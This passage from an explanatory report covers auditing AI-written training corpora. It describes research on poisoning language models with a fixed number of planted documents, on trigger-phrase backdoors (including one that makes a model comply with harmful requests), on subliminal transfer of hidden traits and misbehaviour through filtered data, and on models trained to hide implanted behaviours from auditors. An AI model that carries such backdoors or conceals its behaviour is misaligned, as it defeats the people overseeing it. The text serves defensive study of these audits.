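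The procedure also requires a *negative control*, a deliberately poor dataset that must fail. If the poor dataset passes, the tolerance is too loose or the analyses are too easy, and a pass for any other dataset means little. A failure does not prove that a dataset is poor, because the audit sample may have been too small.

Opoku and Banahene ran two rounds of tests on survey and other public data. AI models trained on 4,000 rows to imitate the real records, using the software's default settings, passed in only one of 18 attempts in the first round, and none of their 12 tables passed in the second. A Gaussian copula, an older statistical method that reproduces each column's distribution and the correlations between columns, passed every time, but so narrowly that the result depended on how the researchers had rounded the tolerance. They recorded their plans in a local file before the tests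 but published the timestamps only afterwards, so outsiders have to trust them about the order of events.

This kind of test can detect corpus-level defects that a rubric misses. A filter trained on messages without disguised requests would do worse on real messages that include some. Disguised requests are less than 6% of the messages, so the overall gap might be within the tolerance. The engineers should therefore declare a separate analysis of these requests, with its own tolerance and enough verified examples. The comparison also requires real training data, which people who turn to synthetic data may not have.

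### Do audit scores predict training value?

A corpus's audit results should help predict how well a model trained on it will perform, but they are an imperfect guide. Nearly half the items in the Self-Instruct data had a fault, yet training on them raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with reference answers. The original GPT-3 often produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, and an item with a wrong answer could still teach it the form of an answer. Once it had learned this, quality did matter, and GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings when trained on outputs that a better model had rewritten.

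Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, directly tested the link between audit quality and downstream utility. An AI wrote news articles and posts with positive or negative sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. The researchers used five selection methods to choose 64 examples each for each language and task, then trained a classifier on each selection plus 64 real examples. Another AI judged whether the chosen examples were labeled correctly.

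| How the method chose examples | Labels the AI judge accepted | Average F1 after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| The first 64, without an audit | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality score from the AI judge | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| Automatic rejection, then at random | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| Automatic rejection, then several audit scores | 90.4% | 0.163 |

The method with the most accepted labels produced a slightly worse classifier than no audit. Within the eight combinations of language and task, the rank correlation between accepted labels and F1 averaged 0.04, so the audit results were almost no help in predicting which method would train the best classifier.

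This evidence is weaker than it seems. The classifiers' average F1 scores were about 0.2 or less, which a three-class classifier can reach by always giving the same answer. In three of the eight combinations, most methods produced exactly the same score, and these combinations account for three of the four negative correlations. Excluding those combinations raises the correlation between the methods' average rankings to 0.50. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the differences between auditing and not auditing could be due to chance.

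No one checked the audit scores against human judgement either. The scores were all automatic, and the AI judge may not have been reliable in languages such as Amharic and Yoruba. The study may therefore show that these scores were poor measures of quality, and that experts' scores would have predicted training value better. Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that strict filters remove unusual examples the classifier needs, but they haven't tested it.

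Adding known errors to a dataset avoids the problem of unreliable scores. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) used 2,818 AI-written examples, mostly customer messages that a small model had to sort by topic, department or urgency. They replaced some labels with wrong ones, trained the model, and tested it on 1,065 other messages whose labels they did not change.

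| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 86.9% | |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 points |
| 20%, each with the most easily confused option | 79.4% | −7.4 points |

An audit would find the same 20% error rate in two of these datasets, but the confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as the random ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the dataset with random errors was as useful as about 1,100 correctly labelled examples, and the one with confusable errors as useful as about 455. The damage also depends on the model. The random errors lowered the main model's score by 3.4 points, but lowered the score of a simpler classifier based on word counts by 6.9.

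The 95% interval for 10% random errors runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so such errors may still do harm. Each row with errors comes from one training run. The researchers also used the test messages to find out which options the model confuses, and this may exaggerate the damage from confusable errors. Because one AI wrote both the training and the test messages, a model that learned that AI's mistakes would appear to be right. An AI from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, but no person checked them.

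Khan and Misri warn that human labellers' errors depend on the individual item, and that neither kind of replacement imitates this. The AI's mistakes on disguised requests also depend on the item, and neither replacement imitates them either. An audit's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much damage such mistakes will do. Engineers who have two versions of a corpus can find out more by training a small model on each and comparing the models on verified real messages, including enough of the rare kinds they care about.

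## Rare, invisible and planted defects that a small sample misses

Suppose the experts check 400 random messages from another corpus of 100,000 and find nothing wrong with any of them. The buyer concludes that the corpus is safe to train on. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The experts drew the sample at random from the same data that the model will train on.
2. A few bad items do little harm, because harm grows with the share of items that are bad.
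3. An expert who reads a bad item can see that it is bad.
4. Nobody has shaped the corpus to pass the check.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable. A clean sample of 400 is consistent with at most about 750 bad items. That number of ordinary mistakes would probably do little damage, since even 10% random errors barely affected Khan and Misri's model. But researchers have found counterexamples to each of the last three premises.

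Random sampling is the easiest assumption to meet, since the auditor draws the sample. The auditor has to draw it after the data is delivered, because a supplier who knows in advance which messages the experts will read can clean only those. The engineers also have to train on the same file the auditor sampled, with nothing added later. To check this, the auditor can record a hash of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and the engineers can compare it with the hash of their own copy before training.

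### A fixed number of planted items

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether harm depends on the share of bad items in the training data. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary training text. The documents were designed to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behaviour was producing gibberish.

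At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create the backdoor, while 100 did not reliably create it in any model. Larger models train on more text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models but only 0.00016% for the largest. The smaller share did not protect the largest models, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

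In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted items mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the size of the running example's corpus, made little difference to the attack's success.

A random sample is much worse at finding a fixed number of items than at estimating a share. To have a good chance of drawing one of 250 planted items, the experts must check about 1.2% of the corpus, however large it is:

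| Size of corpus | Chance that 400 checks include a planted item | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Checking time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 63% | 1,190 | 19 hours |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 11,900 | nearly 5 weeks |
| 10 million | 1% | 119,000 | 47 weeks |

Drawing a planted item helps only if the expert recognises it. If experts recognise half of the planted items they read, the 63% in the first row falls to 39%. They also have to see that a planted item is more than an ordinary mistake. The experts in the running example found 36 wrong labels, and a planted one could easily have been counted as just another error. The earlier acceptance plan, which tolerates three errors in 132 items, would almost always pass a corpus whose only fault was 250 planted messages.

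The evidence covers simple behaviours in fairly small models. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training than to make them produce gibberish. In a related test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training.

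An attacker also needs a way to get the documents into the corpus. Anyone can publish text on the web, where developers collect much of their data. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one of these contractors. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this second route less.

### Traits that no single item shows

Reading every item would not help if the defect is invisible in all of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described such a case in *Subliminal Learning*. The basic experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also ran, has four steps:

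1. Researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love an animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a *student* on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

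*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Computer code and worked maths solutions transmitted preferences too. Teachers that behaved badly in many situations also passed this behaviour on through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

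Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how strongly each output responds to each weight. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, works through the case in which the student minimises its squared distance from the teacher's outputs. The student's first training step then points in the direction JᵀJΔ, and its dot product with the teacher's change is

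Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This can't be negative. The step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, if the change in the teacher's weights doesn't affect its outputs, at right angles to that change. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about. But the theorem covers only a small step, and it doesn't determine how much of a trait will transfer. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so imitating the teacher's outputs may not move it in the same direction.

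Gisler and colleagues extended the experiment from numbers to ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. An AI judge removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed those with suspicious words. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, another copy of the model chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases by a neutral model. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the effect was still 18 points.

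The same method raised the preference for eagles by 11 points, but the effect was below four points for the other three animals tested. A second AI judge rejected only about 2% of the dolphin and eagle paraphrases on unrelated subjects that the first had accepted. The researchers inspected some of the text and found no systematic change in meaning, but they did not do a full human validation. An expert checking whether each paraphrase is faithful would probably approve nearly all of them, whether she read 400 or 10,000.

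Part of a defect can be visible only across the corpus as a whole, like the repetition discussed in the previous section. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws from those frequencies. In tests with three small models, students trained on these artificial lists picked up 40–92% as much of the teacher's preference as students trained on the teacher's own lists. In four somewhat larger models, they picked up 5–36%. The bias in the artificial lists was only in how often each number appeared across them, so no single list could have revealed it.

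Labels, like text, can pass a model's traits to a student trained on them. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher model that preferred a certain animal produced numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student trained on those labels acquired part of the preference. The transfer could increase with more teacher-generated data. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, a small, fixed number of items caused the damage.

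### How far subliminal learning reaches

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student model's answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had none.

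Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model called Pythia-160M, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. They also found some transfer between models that did not share a starting point. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and the median increase in those cases:

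| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes a large difference but isn't strictly necessary. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, students based on Qwen learned none of three animal preferences from OLMo teachers' numbers, and transfer in the other direction failed too. Natural language may transfer preferences between models more easily. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which filtered text passed preferences from one model family to another, probably because text can carry more meaning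 than numbers.

Harmful traits seem to weaken as they pass from a teacher model to its student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that students trained on filtered data misbehaved less often than their teachers. But in a form of training where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, filtering out the visibly bad samples, 15–20% of the total, left the student's rate of misbehaviour about the same.

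In the running example, an AI wrote 100,000 replies for training a chatbot. The risk is greatest if the chatbot starts from the same base model as that AI, as happens when a company trains a model on its own output. Even if the experts approved every reply on facts, helpfulness and safety, the chatbot could still acquire an unwanted trait.

### A corpus shaped to pass

A supplier can shape a corpus to pass an audit without meaning any harm. If the supplier deletes everything an AI checker flags and the buyer uses the same checker, the buyer will find nothing, and any remaining faults will be ones the checker misses. An attacker can do the same on purpose and choose items that also look acceptable to people.

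Selecting which existing examples to include can be enough to plant a bias in a dataset. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how student models acquire biases from data that shows little trace of them, and it includes a method that takes its training pairs from an existing preference dataset. An auditor who checked such pairs one at a time would see real items with nothing added.

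In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well people and automatic tools pick clean images out of a dataset that contains planted images. People did well when the attacker had changed the labels, though they still missed many planted images. When the attacker had made only small changes to the images and left the labels correct, people did little better than random choice. Several automatic tools did worse than random choice on some kinds of attack.

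These mistakes matter because many defences need a clean set as their starting point. If the experts draw the set from the corpus and fail to recognise a planted item, they certify it as clean. Zeng and colleagues added a few bad items to the clean sets of five defences:

| Defence | Bad items in the clean set | Pure clean set | Contaminated clean set | Without the defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
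| Finding planted images (share caught) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% by guessing |
| Recognising models with a backdoor (score out of 100) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9 | 62.8 | 50 by guessing |
| Removing a backdoor with Neural Cleanse (attack success) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| Removing a backdoor with I-BAU (attack success) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| Training despite wrong labels with MW-Net (accuracy) | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

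A single planted image in the clean set made the first defence worse than guessing. If 250 of 100,000 items are planted, a random sample of 100 will include at least one 22% of the time, and it will stay in the clean set unless an expert spots it. Ordinary labelling mistakes did much less damage. MW-Net still beat undefended training by nearly 12 points when a fifth of its clean set was mislabelled. All five tests used small image datasets, so the figures may not carry over to text, but they show that a clean set can be good enough for correcting labelling mistakes but useless for defending against planted data.

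Zeng and colleagues propose a tool that picks out a clean subset of the data without needing one to start from. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Planted items differ statistically from normal ones, so they should end up together. The tool picked entirely clean sets under a wide range of attacks. However, it relies on a statistical difference that existing attacks leave, which a future attacker could try to avoid. A clean set from a trusted source outside the corpus is safer, if one is available.

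### Choosing between answers with a few verified items

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed how much a few trusted items can help even when an attacker controls most of the corpus. In its *semi-verified model*, a fraction α of the corpus is genuine, the rest can be anything, and the learner also has a small verified set.

Without the verified set, the problem may not have a unique solution. Suppose half of the labels follow the engineers' definition of harm, and an attacker has labelled the other half just as consistently by a different definition. An algorithm could learn both definitions, but nothing in the corpus would show which one the engineers wanted.

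An algorithm first uses the corpus to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The learner then uses the verified items to choose among them. The first step works because fake items can shift the answer only slightly if they resemble the genuine ones, and those that would shift it further look different enough for the algorithm to separate them from the genuine items. The length of the list depends on 1/α, not on the size of the corpus.

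Choosing a filter from a list takes far fewer verified items than training one from scratch. The number needed to choose grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose a list has four filters, one of which is right about 90% of messages and the others about 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best filter will score highest on 50 verified messages about 98% of the time. Fifty messages would be far too few to train a filter with thousands of parameters from scratch.

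The guarantees have several conditions:

- The genuine items are independent draws from the distribution that the engineers care about, and the verified items come from the same distribution.
- The genuine data isn't too spread out. The theorems require a limit on its variance, or on a similar property of the gradients.
- The loss is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley and training can't get stuck in the wrong one. Neural networks don't satisfy this.

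Even then, the answer is only approximate. When half or less of the corpus is genuine, the guaranteed error bound for an average is roughly proportional to σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the genuine share of the corpus. If that share falls from 40% to 10%, the bound doubles. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the learner's final choice was rough too. It cites work that leaves the best achievable accuracy an open question.

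The 400 messages in the running example don't qualify as a verified set in this sense, because the experts drew them from the corpus under audit. If an attacker has planted messages in the corpus, the sample will contain them at about the same rate. The engineers would need real messages from outside the corpus, labelled by experts.

The theory's guarantee also covers only average performance on genuine data. Suppose two filters behave identically except when a message contains a secret phrase that no genuine message includes. Both have the same average error on genuine messages, so testing them on verified genuine messages can't reveal which one has the backdoor. If one AI with an unwanted trait wrote the whole corpus, it may contain no genuine data from which to recover the right answer.

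### Searching the whole corpus

Defenders have one advantage because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker has to choose the planted items before the defender inspects the corpus and the trained model. The defender can then keep searching with methods the attacker may not have anticipated.

A program can help find rare defects by scanning every item. In a corpus of 10 million items, 250 of them planted, a program that flags 80% of the planted items and 0.1% of the others would flag about 10,200 items, including 200 planted ones. Experts who checked 400 of the flagged items at random would expect to find about eight planted ones, while a random sample of 400 from the whole corpus would have only a 1% chance of including any. This works despite the program's false alarms, but somebody has to know what kind of defect to look for.

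A search for particular words is easy to evade. Madl trained student models to imitate a teacher model's outputs after removing the name of a company or product from the training targets, so a search of the training data for the name would have found nothing. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its original level, because other words that the model represents similarly to the name carried the preference for it.

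Statistical searches can sometimes identify the subject of a hidden bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) studies text from which researchers had filtered every explicit reference to the teacher model's bias. Earlier tests had found no reliable way to detect or remove such a bias from the data, even for a defender who knew what to look for. Jürß and Liò convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the numbers for comparable clean text, and look for the topics closest to the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when the researchers knew which teacher model the attacker had used and 0.46 when they didn't. A set of verified items could serve as the clean reference for the whole corpus, even when no single suspicious item looks wrong.

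### Testing the trained model

Engineers can also train the model and test it for harm. If they suspect that a chatbot has picked up a preference, they can ask it a few hundred questions and compare its answers with the original model's. But they don't know which questions would reveal a trait they don't suspect.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find such a trait from the changes in a model's weights. They have one teacher generate datasets for several tasks and fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each. A trait the teacher passes on through every dataset should change the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the changes due to useful skills should vary with the task. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change across tasks.

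Suppose the trait changes the weights by 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, and a useful skill changes them by 10 units with a variance of 25. The skill makes up most of the average change, but dividing each average by its variance gives the trait a score of 1/0.01 = 100 and the skill a score of 10/25 = 0.4. The engineers can then exaggerate the resulting direction in the weights and see how the model's behaviour changes. In tests with animal preferences, the exaggerated models began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

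The method works only for traits that transfer consistently and aren't needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently is less dangerous because the student won't show it reliably. That is plausible for preferences but not for backdoors, which can do serious harm even if they appear only once in a million conversations. The method also returns a direction when there is no hidden trait, so the engineers have to judge whether the exaggerated model shows a trait or just a change in competence.

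An audit method's success at finding deliberately implanted behaviours depends partly on how the test models were trained. In *AuditBench* (2026), models often revealed these behaviours when asked directly. The researchers considered this unrealistic and trained the models not to do so. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), a second persona with access to a model's internal state detected hidden cheating with 96% accuracy, while the same model detected none of it when asked to review itself. The 96% figure comes from a single test model.

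Auditors also report hidden goals that don't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no implanted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor correctly concluded only 8% of the time that the model had no hidden quirk. With two other prompts, the auditor was correct about half the time. The model often made up a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged, and the auditor accepted it. An audit like this needs a comparison with a model that was not trained on the suspect corpus.

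Behaviours that appear only under certain conditions are the hardest to find. Souly and colleagues' backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger phrase and did about as well as before on standard tests. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. In Madl's experiments, a tendency to agree with false claims passed from teacher model to student model, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families, even though the researcher knew what the behaviour was. Madl warns that an audit designed for one kind of hidden transfer gives false assurance when used for another.

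### Keeping track of where data came from

When engineers find no problem in the corpus or the model, they can still check *provenance records*, which list the source of each item, such as the contractor, website or AI model. Gisler and colleagues suggest these records as a possible defence against subliminal learning, together with direct tests of the model that generates the data.

The records are most useful after an expert has found one planted item. If the same contractor supplied all 250, the experts can search that contractor's work instead of the rest of the corpus. Without records, finding one suspicious message among 100,000 gives them little idea where the others are. Records can't establish that a source is honest, and text scraped from the web often has no verifiable author.

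For the AI-written replies in the running example, the most important entry is the model that wrote them. If it shares a base model with the new chatbot, the engineers could have an unrelated model write the replies instead. Tang and colleagues' results suggest this would greatly reduce subliminal transfer but might not eliminate it. The engineers should therefore test the replacement model for unwanted behaviour before it produces 100,000 replies, since a trait is much easier to find in a model than in the text it writes.
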